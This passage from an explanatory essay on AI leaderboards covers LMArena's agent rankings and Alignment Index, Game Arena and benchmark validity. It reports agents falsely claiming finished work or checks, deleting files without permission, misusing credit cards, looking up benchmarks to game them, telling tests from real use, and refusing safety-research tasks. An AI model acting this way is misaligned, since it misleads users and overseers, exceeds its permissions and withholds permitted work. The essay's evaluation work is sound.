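| Steerability | The user accepted the model's correction of a mistake |
| Bash recovery | The model needed few attempts to recover from a failed typed command |
| Tool hallucination | The model never called a tool that didn't exist |

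Random assignment matters because people with the hardest jobs might otherwise pick the strongest model and make it look worse than it is. For each signal, the score is a difference:

net improvement = average result with this model − average result with a model drawn at random

If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks, the average is 60% and their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 points. In Arena's first combined ranking, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored −9.2% and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored −25.1%. Each score depends on the other models in the pool, so it can fall when stronger models join.

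This is a better test of practical work than votes are. Someone who asked for a website can open it and see whether it works, and a friendly tone doesn't change whether a command failed. But three of the five signals still depend on the user's reaction, and users can approve unfinished work. Arena found that some agents left part of a job undone and presented the job as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing".

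Two of the signals also rewarded the wrong thing at first. Until 30 September, steerability covered only what a model did after a user corrected it, so a model that got everything right earned no credit, while one that made many mistakes had many chances to score. Bash recovery had a similar fault until 12 October. Arena explained both faults publicly when it fixed them, and many models' bash scores shifted although the models hadn't changed. There is no sign that a developer exploited either fault, but one that trained for the original steerability score would have had little reason to prevent mistakes.

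The revised bash signal uses a language model to decide whether a command failed. Twelve days before that change, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This bias should matter less for commands than for essays, since whether a command failed can usually be checked.

### The Alignment Index

The Alignment Index uses the same kind of sessions to count failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, where an agent claims to have finished work that it hasn't. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena reported that Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored near the top, and that newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

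This is the LMArena ranking that comes closest to answering the strong reading of Hind's argument. An agent may please a user by falsely claiming to have tested its code, but here the false claim counts against it. Using real sessions also makes it harder for a model to behave better when tested than it does at work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models can reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when prompted to do so, which means a model could behave better in a laboratory test than in ordinary use.

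The index's 90,000 sessions come to only about 3,300 per model. If a model failed seriously in 1% of its sessions, the margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point either way, so the index couldn't reliably distinguish it from a model that failed in 1.3%. Deception is also hard to count because a user who believes a false claim won't complain about it, so a human or automated reviewer has to find the evidence in the session record.

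LMArena controls these rankings, sells evaluations to companies that appear in them, and now competes in some of them. On 12 October 2026 it released a new version of Max, software that routes requests to models, and advertised "frontier performance in Agent Arena" at 37% lower cost than the top models. On 2 October it reported training image models on 5 million of its users' votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of these models, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place in the live text-to-image ranking.

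The image result is relevant to the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*, whose training experiment used an AI judge. In the image experiment, human voters ranked the trained model, and it did very well. The explicit criteria may account for part of the gain, and images differ from text, but LMArena has now shown that its votes can help build a model that ranks higher on its leaderboard.

### When an exam changes

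Artificial Analysis, a private company, combines the results of many tests into one number, its Intelligence Index, rather than asking the public to choose a winner. In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entered the index in fourth place and attracted a lot of attention. The following week Artificial Analysis released version 5, in which 60% of the test uses private questions or withheld answers, and Kimi dropped to ninth. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, called the effect on Kimi's ranking "devastating".

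Pearl links the new questions to an effort to curb "benchmaxxing", which means preparing a model with old test questions from the internet. Kimi may have fallen because it was prepared this way, but the fall doesn't prove it. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thought American models were ahead in mathematics and science because the Chinese laboratories he had spoken to had not made those subjects a priority.

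A change in the mix of subjects can reverse a ranking even if no one cheats. Suppose model A scores 80 in programming and 50 in science, while model B scores 60 and 66. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 63. If science counts for two-thirds of the total, B leads by 64 to 60. To find out whether Kimi had learned old questions, a researcher would need to compare its scores on public and hidden questions of the same difficulty in the same subject.

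The day after version 5 of the index appeared, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said in the second sentence that the model ranked first on it. Google had mentioned LMArena in the same place when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis had tested Carbon before its release, so companies can also have a result ready on launch day from an index that has no voters.

LMArena's critics publish rankings too. Surge AI, which attacked the quality of LMArena's votes, ranks models on how well they read professional charts, and Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6 Astra by 71.6% to 71%. This supports Hind's view that companies use rankings to get attention, but it weakens the idea that arenas are special.

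### Games with a clear winner

When models compete in a game, there is no doubt about which one won. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, which Google owns, run Game Arena, where models play chess, poker and Werewolf against each other. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) justify this approach partly on the grounds that human and AI judges apply inconsistent standards and may reward length or flattery. Games also get harder as the opponents improve, so scores don't approach a maximum the way they do on fixed tests.

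The researchers took care to reduce luck. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, half with each colour. In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands, and the same cards came up twice with the players' seats swapped, so neither model could win just by getting better cards. The results for six of the models show how much the order depends on the game:

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings per 100 hands, in big blinds |
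|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

The unit of poker winnings is the big blind, a compulsory bet. The best chess player in the table lost money at poker. Rankings within a single game also depend on the measure used. Grok 4 came third in poker by total winnings because its wins were large, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

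The larger problem is that skill at a game may not be relevant to other tasks. The chess ratings imply that Claude Opus 4.5 would score about one point in 500 games against Gemini 3 Pro, yet on LMArena's expert prompts Opus scored 105 points more than Grok 4.1. A developer could move up the chess rankings by training its model on chess, and the improvement would be genuine, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted a contract explained. Werewolf is an odder target because some players have to hide their identity and mislead the others, so training a model to win could teach it to deceive. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues see the game as a safe way to study deception.

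Game Arena also openly seeks an audience. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, announced three livestreams with the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and well-known poker players. Kelly called the platform independent and reported that Google's models held the top two places in chess and Werewolf. Google's ownership is a reason for caution, but the company published the poker results even though its flagship model did badly. The project releases its code and full records of play, so outsiders can check more of its work than they can of LMArena's.

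### Rankings that readers weight for themselves

A school and a software company need different things from a model, so they need different rankings. Jung and colleagues built an interface that adjusts the ranking when users choose which kinds of LMArena prompts to count and how much weight to give each. Users can also read the prompts in a category, which helps because a label such as "education" may cover questions far above a teenager's level.

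The main table is close enough for some readers. Jung and colleagues compared the overall ranking of models with the ranking in each of 53 categories, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and applied engineering, but only 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for processing and analysing data.

Their tool reuses the same votes, so it keeps the voters' mistakes, and its narrow categories contain little data. The interface divides 135,634 votes on 53 models into 400 fine categories, or about 340 votes per category. With two models in each battle, each model averages about 13 battles per category, far too few for a reliable ranking. In the 53 broader categories, each model averages about 97 battles, which still gives a win rate a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

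This alternative does the most to weaken the contest for attention, because a ranking that differs for every reader has no single first place to announce. A company could still advertise the weights that favor its model. Jung and colleagues tested the interface in 45-minute sessions with ten people who had experience with AI models. The sessions were enough to learn how people might use it, but not whether they would choose better models.

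### Hidden questions and outside examiners

If developers can't see a test's questions, they can't train on them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions. FutureHouse could challenge answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read them. The questions are also hard to keep secret. If a model runs on its developer's own computers, testers have to send the questions there. And as the FrontierMath case showed, a company that pays for a test can have access to questions the public can't see.

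Besides keeping questions secret, an outside examiner can check how agents do their work. Kapoor et al. (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to help inspect the records of agents' work as well as their final answers. They found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and agents that misused credit cards when booking flights. A score based only on final answers could miss both. They also found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their runs, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for it. They published all the records, so others can look for problems they missed.

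UK AISI instead looks for particular dangers. In one study, it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with certain research tasks. Developers can't easily use a result like that to claim first place. But this kind of testing requires access to the models, and an examiner presumably needs the developer's cooperation to test a preview.

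### Do the tests measure what their names promise?

All these methods raise the question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. "Mathematical ability" could mean getting sums right in an accounting program or finding a new proof. A test's makers should choose a definition and then show that the questions fit it.

Many other tests don't avoid the problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review led by researchers at Oxford, examined 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, more than half had a contested definition of the quality they were testing, or none. Slightly less than half had no reported justification or evidence that they measured that quality.

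By this standard LMArena is a fair measure of visitors' preferences, but not of which model is best. The Alignment Index has the same problem, since "alignment" covers much more than the failures the index counts.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue that better tests would not be enough. They say benchmarks determine which work counts as progress, so researchers who study less widely spoken languages, for instance, get little recognition if the famous tests are in English. They add that rich companies can compete for high scores while smaller laboratories can't afford to, and that the winners gain the prestige and money to shape the next round. They use the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression to describe these harms, and call them avoidable because powerful companies could change the system.

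They treat public voting as a step towards wider participation, but repeat other scholars' warning that companies present it as democratic while using the public's unpaid labour. LMArena's visitors get free access to models in return, but they have no say over the rules and can't use their votes to object to the contest itself.

Branford and Kraft are persuasive about who sets the terms of competition, but they go too far when they infer that many benchmarks are largely useless because evidence of their validity is missing. A test that runs a program and checks its output can be informative even if the test's makers never defined "coding ability". Branford and Kraft propose testing models repeatedly for each particular use and letting the people affected dispute the criteria, but they don't report a trial of this approach. It would suit a hospital choosing a system for its patients and would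 give companies little to advertise, but it would also be slow and expensive.

### What to take from an LMArena rank

Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions can reasonably use LMArena's text table to make a shortlist. Models near the top have pleased many people who didn't know which company's model they were judging. A gap of less than about ten points often means nothing, and many users wouldn't notice even a 40-point gap. The category closest to the reader's own work is a better guide than the main table if it has enough votes. For factual questions, the reader can also use a version of the ranking, launched in July 2026, that takes accuracy into account.

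Rankings also go out of date. Epoch AI, which combines many test results into an index, found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A model's current first place is therefore a poor basis for a software purchase that takes six months.

For programming, the text table is a poor substitute for a ranking of agents. Gemini 4 Carbon was first for text on 22 November 2026 but seventh in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which drew on more than a million sessions. That index also lists what a typical task costs and how long it takes:

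| Model and effort setting | Index | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,315 | $4.71 | 9 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 1,241 | $2.13 | 21 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Medium) | 1,232 | $0.80 | 7 minutes |

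Fable led by 107 points, but on task completion alone it was only four points ahead of Opus, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than both. A buyer who mainly wants the job finished might not pay four times as much for Fable. The effort setting can matter as much as the model, since GPT-6.1 Sol lost only nine points at medium effort, for well under half the cost. Costs may also differ outside LMArena, because Arena found that the software around a coding model can change them considerably even when success rates are similar.

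A short private test is more useful than a small difference in rank. The buyer can give two shortlisted models 20 typical tasks, have a colleague hide the models' names, and check the facts before choosing the better answer for each task. If the models were equally good and there were no ties, one of them would win 15 or more of the 20 only about 4% of the time. A result of 11 to 9 would be a good reason to buy the cheaper one.
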